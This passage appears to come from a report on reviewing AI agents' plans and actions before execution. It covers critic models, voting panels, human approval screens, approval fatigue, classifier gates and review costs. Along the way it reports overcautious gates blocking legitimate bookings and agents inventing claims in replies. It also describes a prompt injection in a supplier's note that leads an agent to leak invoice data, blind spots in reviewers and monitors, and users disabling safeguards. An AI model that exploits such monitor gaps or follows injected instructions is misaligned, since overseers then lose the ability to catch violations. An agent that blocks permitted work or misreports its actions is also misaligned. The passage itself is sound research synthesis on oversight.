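Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, obtained a similar result with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7 percent. This was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so GPT-5.4's ability may account for much of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Because the errors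 were planted, the study can't show whether an outside model is better at finding Claude's own mistakes.

When planner and critic make the same error, neither objects, so the error goes unnoticed. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no labels. A developer puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "the van counts towards the $4,000" and "the van does not count towards the $4,000". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if both models do so, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the check revealed 30 to 78 percent of shared errors in their written answers. It can't find cases in which both models consistently accept the wrong claim, such as a settled misreading of the budget.

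### Taking several votes

Another remedy is to ask the critic several times and follow the majority. As with votes in self-critique, this helps with occasional slips but not with a consistent misreading. Suppose the critic in the trip example votes three times on each plan, with the same chance of a miss each time. For the 50 ordinary violations, the chance of a miss falls from 10 percent with a single vote to 2.8 percent with a majority, so the expected misses fall from 5 to 1.4. For the 50 that rest on the shared misreading, the chance rises from 90 percent to 97.2 percent, so the expected misses rise from 45 to 48.6. The expected total is still 50, even though the critic reviews each plan three times.

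In 50 of the faulty runs in Mohammadi's experiment, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", when the records mentioned no subscription. A majority of three votes missed 42 of the 50. In 32 of those 42, all three votes were to approve the run, so no way of counting the votes could have caught the fault. Rejecting a run after a single objection would have caught the other 10, raising the detection rate for this fault from 16 to 36 percent and false alarms from 1 to 2 percent of correct runs. Majority voting did no better overall than a single review.

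Mahmud saw the same pattern in hardware review. Three models each judged every design five times, and between 93 and 94 percent of designs received five identical votes. Taking the majority vote either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 percentage points.

Votes from different models overlap less, but a panel still contains far fewer independent opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated the number with a standard formula. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they carry about as much information as

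n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so n was 9/4.13, or about 2.2. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member did better than the panel. People also disagree about many of these items, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share.

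A panel with few independent votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked labels for online shopping. The panel amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes but was more accurate than any single judge in it. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. In Mahmud's results, however, a majority vote of three models from different developers only equalled the best single reviewer, at 97.4 percent.

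### Giving the critic different evidence

A critic can also be given information that the planner lacks. No number of models can tell from the step "book the hotel, $1,150" whether the rate is refundable, but a critic that receives the cancellation terms can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't find such a blind spot by examining itself, because its report would be the same in either case. It can learn of the blind spot only from an observer that can tell the two cases apart.

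In Mohammadi's study, Qwen2.5-14B couldn't distinguish 200 faulty runs from correct ones when it was given only each run's final reply. When it was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the 100 correct runs. In a later test, Mohammadi gave it every step but asked only about the reply, and it flagged 138 of the 200. To catch every faulty run, the model needed both the steps and an instruction to check them.

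Extra evidence didn't help the judge catch the invented sentences. The records showed no cancelled subscription, but the judge seldom compared the reply with them. In one case it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the run with a stated confidence of 92 percent.

The misread budget is a harder case than the hotel because the planner and critic both see the rule and misread it the same way. The critic needs information about what the rule means, not more details about the van. For example, the finance department could state that the $4,000 covers all transport. Code can then add up the prices, so neither model has to interpret the budget again.

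## Human approval of plans

A person may have information that the planner and critic lack, such as whether the finance department meant the $4,000 to cover a van. Plan approval lets that person correct a misreading before the agent spends any money, but only if they notice it.

### What the person has to do

Someone reviewing the trip plan has four jobs:

1. Read the steps and notice what they leave out, such as the hotel's cancellation terms.
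2. Recall the rules. If the screen shows only the plan, the reviewer has to remember all three.
3. Foresee the consequences. This means adding up the prices and working out what the agent might do under a loose instruction such as "book the hotel".
4. Approve the plan, edit it or reject it.

Products offer users different choices at the last step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) contrasts a simple choice between "allow" and "deny" with reviews in which the user can attach comments. Refusal alone may not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

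A well-designed screen can spare the reviewer some of the work of remembering rules and predicting what an action will do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of which broke a user's rule. In one scenario, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note led the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor. The user had approved both the tool and the recipient, so a reviewer could spot the violation only by knowing the rule and what was in the file.

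| What the screen showed | Violating actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

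Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, because only 20 people used each screen. The fuller screens also made people better at telling violations from harmless actions, not just stricter. By the formula used earlier for critics and gates, the short description cut the odds that an approved action was a violation by 40 percent (0.55/0.917 = 0.60), and the last screen cut them by 72 percent (0.242/0.858 = 0.28).

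The experiment covered single actions, but a plan approval screen could use the same design. For the trip, it could show the three rules above the plan, followed by the total of $4,130 and the outside address that would receive the passport numbers.

### Dozens of prompts or one plan

Approving a plan takes one decision, while approving every action may take dozens in a session. Anthropic's engineers describe the result of such frequent approvals as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one developer reports that repeated confirmations trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

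Some people stop reading approval prompts or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

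Anthropic published figures from its product Claude Code in August 2026. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. About 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Most permission prompts concern safe commands, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89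 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic's totals allow a fuller breakdown of the 1,053 commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same cases, as a planner and critic do when they misread the same rule. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have stopped only 6 of the 116 that it missed.

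The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. This pattern fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others.

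There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and knew less about what was normal. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant prompts lead to unsafe behaviour, but pointed out that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through. Most importantly for plan review, the planted item was a single command, so the 13.6 percent figure does not directly measure how many violations people catch in plans.

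### What a rejected plan means

The 39 percent doesn't show that people catch violations in plans either. A user may reject a compliant plan because it uses an unfamiliar software library, includes too much detail or solves the wrong problem. A rejection rate mixes these cases with violations that the user caught:

rejection rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Suppose 5 percent of plans break a rule. Users would reject 39 percent of all plans if they caught every violation and also rejected 36 percent of the compliant plans. They would reject the same share if they caught no violations and rejected 41 percent of the compliant plans. A 39 percent rejection rate is therefore compatible with any miss rate from 0 to 100 percent.

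In a small study by Felder and colleagues, 16 developers each reviewed a plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They made 54 requests or comments in total. Only 7 corrected or added something the software had to do, while 12 concerned the plan's presentation and 11 asked for clarification. The results suggest that much of what people object to in a plan has little to do with rules, though not all the comments were rejections.

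Rejection rates also vary between products. Felder and colleagues cite a coding agent called HULA, whose users approved 82 percent of its successfully generated plans.

### When people edit an assistant's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study of everyday assistants, tested whether involving people in planning improves results. In the study, 248 online participants carried out six tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. The agent's actions were simulated. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action.

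Three of the six starting plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it would carry out only one exchange unless someone split the step.

The table shows results for the two groups in which the agent carried out the plan without further checks. The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5.

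| Task | Plan rating, no editing | Plan rating, editing allowed | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm setting | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

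Editing helped with the currency plan, although most people still didn't fix it. Editing lowered the ratings of all three plans that had started out perfect. With all four groups included, it made a statistically significant difference to the final result in only two tasks, where it helped with currency exchange and hurt with alarm setting.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Editing did not make their trust more accurate overall. In the two groups that couldn't edit, the published averages imply that people trusted about 87 percent of plans, whether flawed or perfect.

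This comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the agent often completed the credit card payment correctly despite the flaws in its plan. The currency plan is a clearer case because it never worked without editing, yet at least 80 percent of the people in those two groups trusted it. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look right. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

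For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error that a plan reviewer can't catch. When people could check each action but not edit the plan, the share of correct results rose from 6 to 23 percent. Being involved in planning also made people feel more mental strain, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan.

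These results have limited relevance to rule enforcement because the flaws in the plans were mostly badly divided steps and missing or mismatched details, not violations of bans or budgets. A newer model would also make fewer such mistakes, so people would have fewer plans to repair and more chances to make a good plan worse.

### Planning jointly with an agent

Reviewers can help write the plan as well as judge it. Mozannar and colleagues, who built Magentic-UI, hypothesize that this can reveal when the agent has misunderstood a vague request, draw on the user's own planning skill, and let the user watch the agent less closely later.

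Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they planned with coding agents by questioning the agent's choices, breaking large tasks into small ones, and sometimes writing a piece of code to show what they meant. The developers found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed, since requirements that seemed obvious to them might not be obvious to the agent. They also rarely watched the agent work, so they had to catch most problems when reviewing the plan or checking the final code.

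Many developers don't read plans closely, though. Of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed, six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing straight through review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo the change. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Checking the result instead of the plan is reasonable for code that a developer can discard, but it wouldn't work for the trip, because nobody can take back an email containing passport numbers.

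Some relevant rules were not in any file the agent could read. One plan relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". Human review is most valuable in such cases, but a reviewer cannot tell from a polished plan that a rule is missing.

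Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, which marks each important assumption in a plan as supported by evidence or merely asserted, and lets the developer comment on any passage. It also adds tests for judging the finished work. In an experiment, 16 developers used Waypoint to plan one new feature for a bookmarking app and an ordinary plan mode to plan another.

With Waypoint, the developers made 83 requests or comments, compared with 54 without it, and 15 of these concerned what the software had to do, compared with 7. They spent about twice as long on review. They were more willing on average to let the agent carry out the plan (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38), but their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly. They may therefore have become more confident without understanding the plan better. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a real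 difference.

The agents then carried out all 32 plans. With Waypoint, they met 31 of the 33 checkable requirements that came from the developers and were included in the plans, compared with 11 of 18 without it. The two sets of requirements differed, so these figures don't cleanly compare compliance. The researchers planted no violations, so the study doesn't measure how often violations go unnoticed.

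When an agent revises its plan, the reviewer also has to compare the new version with the old one. In an early test of *Plover* (2026), a system for editing agents' plans, one of six participants had trouble doing this because the step numbers had changed and the labels marking the changes were sometimes wrong. If the trip planner finds a cheaper hotel and also rewrites the other steps, the manager needs to see the changes to those steps as well as the new price.

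### Whether agents wear out their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that better plan screens would solve only part of the problem and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Agents also produce more material than a person can follow, and people tend to accept suggestions from automated systems. Some developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, despite evidence that agents often depart from their plans.

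They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer then treats approvals in training as a sign of success, the next model learns to write plans that are easy to skim and hard to question. Reviewers become less careful, and their approvals become a worse training signal.

Their proposals fall into six groups, and most could apply to plan approval:

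| Proposal | Example for the trip plan |
|---|---|
| Add friction where it matters | The manager names the assumption behind the approval before the button works |
| Ask for fewer, better-chosen decisions | A program checks the budget, and the manager reviews related bookings together |
| Monitor the quality of review | The company plants a known violation in a plan and sees whether the manager finds it |
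| Train reviewers | The manager regularly plans a trip without AI |
| Limit the workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Design the role | The reviewer has no targets for the number of trips booked |

A company could directly measure how many bad plans its reviewers approve by planting violations, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Anthropic's 39 percent figure does not measure this. However, the tests in the earlier sections show that planted faults can be easier to find than a planner's own mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Users may also dislike the added friction.

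Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often while a long plan is already running. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these won't be enough, because a tired or unskilled reviewer can't make good use of them and no interface can remove a production target. They also reject the claim that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, arguing that nobody has demonstrated such models and that laws and safety policies still rely on human oversight.

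The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's data suggests that people lose attention within a session, but it can't show a lasting loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw their evidence for lasting effects mostly from other uses of AI and from older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is a prediction, and they don't test their proposals on people who approve plans.

### Fewer, weightier decisions

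A common response to approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer but more important decisions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) makes this argument for plan mode, in which users review the overall strategy once instead of each step and can still step in while the agent works. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgement over strategy. xAI's coding agent likewise asks users to approve a plan even when they have set it to approve actions automatically. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, since they also recommend grouping related actions and saving people's attention for decisions that need it.

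People don't necessarily make better decisions when they have fewer to make. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to decide whether to approve each action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

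The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60 percent of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with about 40 percent when people were asked to approve each action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

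Yan's results also complicate Anthropic's comparison of people and classifiers. When a model reviewed the actions, about 46 percent of the overreaching ones went ahead, so the model did no better than people asked to approve each action. Those people stopped about 60 percent of the overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants may have stayed alert because they saw only 18 prompts and more than a third of the actions were overreaching. People would probably do worse in ordinary use, where violations are rarer and sessions are longer.

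A compromise is to approve the plan and then check the work at a few chosen points. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to place these checks, balancing the time each one takes against the time needed to redo work when an error is found late. In a test with 48 people, 81 percent preferred these checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54 percent less time. The study did not measure missed violations, and its schedule is designed for errors that people can fix by redoing the work. For the trip, the manager would also need a check before any irreversible step, such as paying for a non-refundable room.

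## What review costs and when it pays

Review costs something even when the plan is fine. For the trip plan, the company could face five kinds of cost:

- **Model calls:** a critic has to read the plan, and each rejection leads to another draft and another review.
- **Delay:** the agent waits for the verdict while fares may be rising.
- **Lost work:** after a false alarm, the planner redoes a compliant plan or gives up on it.
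- **Human attention:** a manager who reads plans isn't doing other work.
- **Switching off:** annoyed users may disable the review, which then catches nothing.

### A break-even rule

Let L be the average loss when a violation goes ahead, c the cost of one review, and d the cost of one false alarm. As before, p is the base rate, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate. Without review, violations cost an average of pL per plan. With review, they cost pmL, so the saving is p(1 − m)L. The company pays c for every plan, and d for the share (1 − p)a that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review therefore pays when

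p(1 − m)L > c + (1 − p)ad

The figures in the next table are invented. They assume that a violation in a trip plan costs $200 on average and that the manager spends five minutes on each plan, at $60 an hour.

| | Critic model | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a review, c | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost of a false alarm, d | $2 | $5 |
| Miss rate, m | 20% | 30% |
| False alarm rate, a | 5% | 10% |
| If 10% of plans break a rule: saving / cost per plan | $16.00 / $0.14 | $14.00 / $5.45 |
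| If 1% of plans break a rule: saving / cost per plan | $1.60 / $0.15 | $1.40 / $5.50 |

When 10 percent of plans break a rule, either reviewer is worth paying for. At 1 percent, only the critic is. Solving the rule for p gives the base rate at which the answer flips:

p = (c + ad) / ((1 − m)L + ad)

This is 3.9 percent for the manager and about 0.09 percent for the critic. At a base rate of 1 percent, the manager's review pays for itself once a violation costs more than about $785.

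A critic that is cheap to run can still cost more than it saves, usually because of false alarms. Suppose each false alarm delays a booking overnight and the fare rises by $100. At a base rate of 1 percent, the critic would then cost $5.00 per plan and save only $1.60.

Whether to add a second reviewer depends on how many violations the first one misses. If 10 percent of plans break a rule, about 2.3 percent of the plans the critic approves still break one. Having the manager review those approved plans would save $3.20 per plan but cost $5.49, so it isn't worth the money, although it would be without the critic. It would save even less if the manager tended to miss the same violations as the critic.

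Han and colleagues use a similar calculation to compare reviewers that cost the same to run. They score each reviewer as (1 − m) − wa, where w = (1 − p)d / (pL). For the critic in the table, w is 0.09 when 10 percent of plans break a rule and 0.99 when 1 percent do, so false alarms count 11 times as much at the lower rate.

The rule assumes that the planner can repair a rejected plan at no cost, which is often untrue. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested an action gate with two small open models, and the agent failed to find a compliant alternative in nearly 85 percent of interventions. A company should therefore subtract the cost of repairs and abandoned jobs from L. It should also be careful with averages, since a $200 average could include a rare leak that costs millions.

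### Calls, money and delay

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* has the best figures on how many model calls whole-plan review takes. Writing one plan for each of 1,000 Blocksworld problems takes 1,000 calls. With self-critique and up to ten rounds of revision, Gemini 1.5 Pro needed about 6,100 to 6,300 calls.

| Setup, 1,000 problems | Model calls | Valid final plans |
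|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 1,000 | about 560 |
| Self-critique with worked examples | 6,300 | 797 |
| The same, two votes per plan | 12,200 | 845 |
| The same, five votes per plan | 14,000 | 846 |

Self-critique used about 22 extra calls per additional valid plan, while going from one vote to five used about 157. Two votes did as well as five, perhaps because a tie counted as a rejection, so one vote against a plan was enough to reject it. The votes can run at the same time, so adding more raises the cost more than the delay.

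The delay an action gate adds can matter more than the money it costs. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a gate that reads the conversation and the company's policy before an airline agent changes a record. The agent and the gate used the same model. The costs per task below are calculated from the totals for 200 simulated conversations.

| Model | Extra cost per task | Median time per check | Extra time per task | Tasks solved in all four attempts |
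|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 cents | 7.9 seconds | 13 seconds (40%) | 46% → 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 cents | 11.3 seconds | 19 seconds (49%) | 72% → 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7 cents | 19.2 seconds | 45 seconds (66%) | 48% → 60% |

A smaller model can shorten the wait. When GPT-5.4-mini was the checker for GPT-5.4, the median check took 2.6 seconds, and tasks took about as long as they did without a gate. *Think Before You Act* puts the cost of JevAct's judge, Kev, at no more than $0.0017 per airline task, compared with about $0.02 for GPT-4.1 in the same role. The agents solved about as many tasks with either judge.

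Some runs can cost far more than the average. Sah and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with one that also had a planning stage and a verifier for each action. These additions multiplied the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2 and the number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, by 2.0 to 2.8. Token use rose faster because the model had to reread a longer history on each call. In one setup, the average task used 130,000 tokens, but 5 percent of tasks used at least 355,000.

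The cost of review depends largely on which model does the extra work. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested reviews of finished work on command-line tasks. Rejecting the agent's work and telling it to continue raised the total cost by 60 to 76 percent. Using a separate, cheaper model as a critic raised it by 13 to 25 percent, including the agent's revisions, and improved accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points. However, the critic could run its own tests on the finished work, which a plan reviewer can't do.

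There is little comparable evidence on critics that judge whole plans. In *VReAct* (2026), a very small pilot, a judge rejected all five plans it reviewed, and the system then did each task without a plan. Those runs averaged 14.8 model calls, compared with 11.8 for the same system with no planning stage. The judge may still have been right to reject the plans, because only 1 of the pilot's 12 runs that carried out a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 runs that did not carry one out.

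### Work lost to false alarms

Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, a gate made of ordinary code that has access to the proposed action but not the conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of tasks solved in all four attempts from 72 to 58 percent overall, and from 50 to 19 percent on tasks that required changing a record. The gate blocked legitimate changes, and the agent often failed to complete the task afterward.

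PolicyGuard also blocked many actions in tasks that called for a change, but it identified the missing step for the agent, such as asking the customer to confirm. Such a block may add only one more exchange with the customer. Some blocks did more damage. In one case, a customer confirmed the changes and the payment and told the agent to go ahead, but PolicyGuard rejected the action because the customer had not used the word "yes". The agent solved that task in one of four attempts with PolicyGuard and in all four without it.

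Anthropic designed auto mode so that a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. When the classifier flags an action, it returns its reason, and Claude tries another approach. Anthropic points out that if every false alarm ended the session, even a rate of 0.4 percent would be a serious problem in long sessions.

### Interruptions

The human attention an action gate saves can far outweigh the computing it uses. In the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 Codex actions that reached it and denied the other 7. Codex continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

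Under manual approval, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone. OpenAI says sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to judge an action from a short description. At that speed, 720 decisions would take 3.2 hours, and 3 would take less than a minute.

A gate could avoid all interruptions by approving everything, so fewer interruptions are an improvement only if violations don't increase. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence because flagged sessions aren't typical and a model graded them. Anthropic also reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25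 percent more code changes, but enthusiastic users may have been more likely to adopt it.

### Three ways to save

The simplest way to reduce reviewing is to check only actions the user can't undo. Claude Code lets its agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without a classifier call, because version control keeps the earlier versions. PolicyGuard checks only calls that change records, which came to 1.3 to 1.6 checks per airline task. For the trip, the company could review the hotel and the email but skip the refundable flights and the van. It would then miss the $130 overspend, although it could still cancel the van. It would also need to treat the hotel as irreversible until someone had looked up the terms. Exemptions can also be too broad. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, more than a third of the violations were in exempted actions.

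Review also takes less compute if every action gets a quick check and only those it flags get a careful one. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the careful stage runs on fewer than one in ten ordinary actions and can reuse most of the processing from the quick stage. Suppose a quick check takes 1 unit of compute and a careful one takes 10. If the quick check flags 8.5 percent of actions, the two stages use an average of 1.85 units per action, compared with 10 for careful review of everything. However, any violation the quick check misses will not get a careful review.

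A quick check can also screen drafts for a slow one. *Bayesian control for coding agents* (2026) considers a case where a full test of a code change takes 90 units, a critic model 5 and a syntax check 1. Using quick critics to decide which drafts reach the full test is more useful when that test is this slow. The risk here is instead that a critic may reject a draft the full test would have passed.

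The remaining way to save is to cap the number of revisions. In the self-critique experiments, much of the improvement came in the first round. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of reviews of finished work, accuracy was 62.7 percent after one round, 65.6 percent after two and 66.1 percent after four. Four critics working at the same time reached 65.8 percent and cost 19 percent less than four rounds, because the agent revised its work only once.

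Agents that fail to fix a problem quickly may never fix it. Sah and colleagues recorded 2,414 runs of consecutive rejections, more than 95 percent of which ended after one rejection. Only 28 reached the limit of three, and in those the verifier gave the same reason each time. The system then accepted the last proposal anyway, but only one of the 28 led to a completed task.

Capping the number of review rounds leaves some plans unrepaired that another round would have fixed. If the last draft then goes through unchecked, as in JevAct, it may also break the rule. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. Codex stops after repeated denials.

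### One plan review or many action checks

Checking each action in a long plan separately uses many tokens, because every check repeats the instructions and background. Han and colleagues measured token use for models reviewing planned actions before they ran, and found that one review of n steps used about 655 + 135n tokens. For the trip's four steps, one review would use 1,195 tokens and four separate checks would use 3,160. For 20 steps, the totals would be 3,355 and 15,800. However long the plan, one review would still use at least a sixth as many tokens as separate checks, unless each separate check also had to reread a growing history.

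The cheaper review raised many more false alarms. Han and colleagues gave six models sequences of one to eight actions in which the last action was either correct or wrong. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on online retail tasks, with the token cost from the formula:

| Actions per review | Tokens per action | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 790 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 2 | 463 | 0% | 19% |
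| 3 | 353 | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 266 | 0% | 74% |
| 8 | 217 | 0% | 100% |

When the model reviewed eight actions at once, it rejected every sequence, so its verdict was useless. Eight separate checks, each with a false alarm rate of about 3 percent, would wrongly flag about 23 percent of correct sequences if the errors were independent. All six models did best with one or two actions per review, both on the retail test and on tasks involving several apps, though the retail test had only 31 correct sequences.

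One major cause of false alarms was missing information. A later action often depends on the result of an earlier one, such as an order number, and the reviewer couldn't see those results before the plan ran. When Han and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B the results from a recorded run, its false alarm rate on eight actions fell from 94 to 29 percent.

A single plan review therefore makes most sense for rules that don't depend on later results, such as the trip budget. For the other rules, Dantas and colleagues describe runtime checks that look a few steps ahead, which would spread the fixed overhead over several actions. The retail results suggest that each check should cover very few actions.

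### When users switch review off

The break-even rule covers only the plans and actions that reach the reviewer. If users keep review on for a share u of their work, review catches a share u(1 − m) of all violations, where m is the share it misses in the work it checks. A stricter reviewer can therefore catch fewer violations overall if it leads users to turn review off more often.

The first stage of Anthropic's classifier catches 93.4 percent of overreaching actions on its own, while both stages together catch 83 percent with far fewer false alarms. If the extra false alarms led users to take more than about 11 percent of their work out of review, the first stage alone would catch fewer overreaching actions overall than both stages together (0.89 × 0.934 = 0.83). This assumes that users of the two-stage version keep all their work in review and that overreach is equally common in all work.

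Many users have already removed manual checks. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and that another 43 percent had rules for programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

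OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a "sizable minority" had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off. Other users avoid the prompts by switching to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox's limits.

These figures don't show why each user loosened the checks. Some may work in isolated environments where mistakes do little harm, and others may be tired of approving safe commands. Both companies respond by making review less of a nuisance. While auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest approval rules, so the classifier still checks the commands those rules would have allowed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might slightly increase token use, cost and delay. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging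 individual and team subscribers for the extra tokens, so they have one less reason to turn it off.
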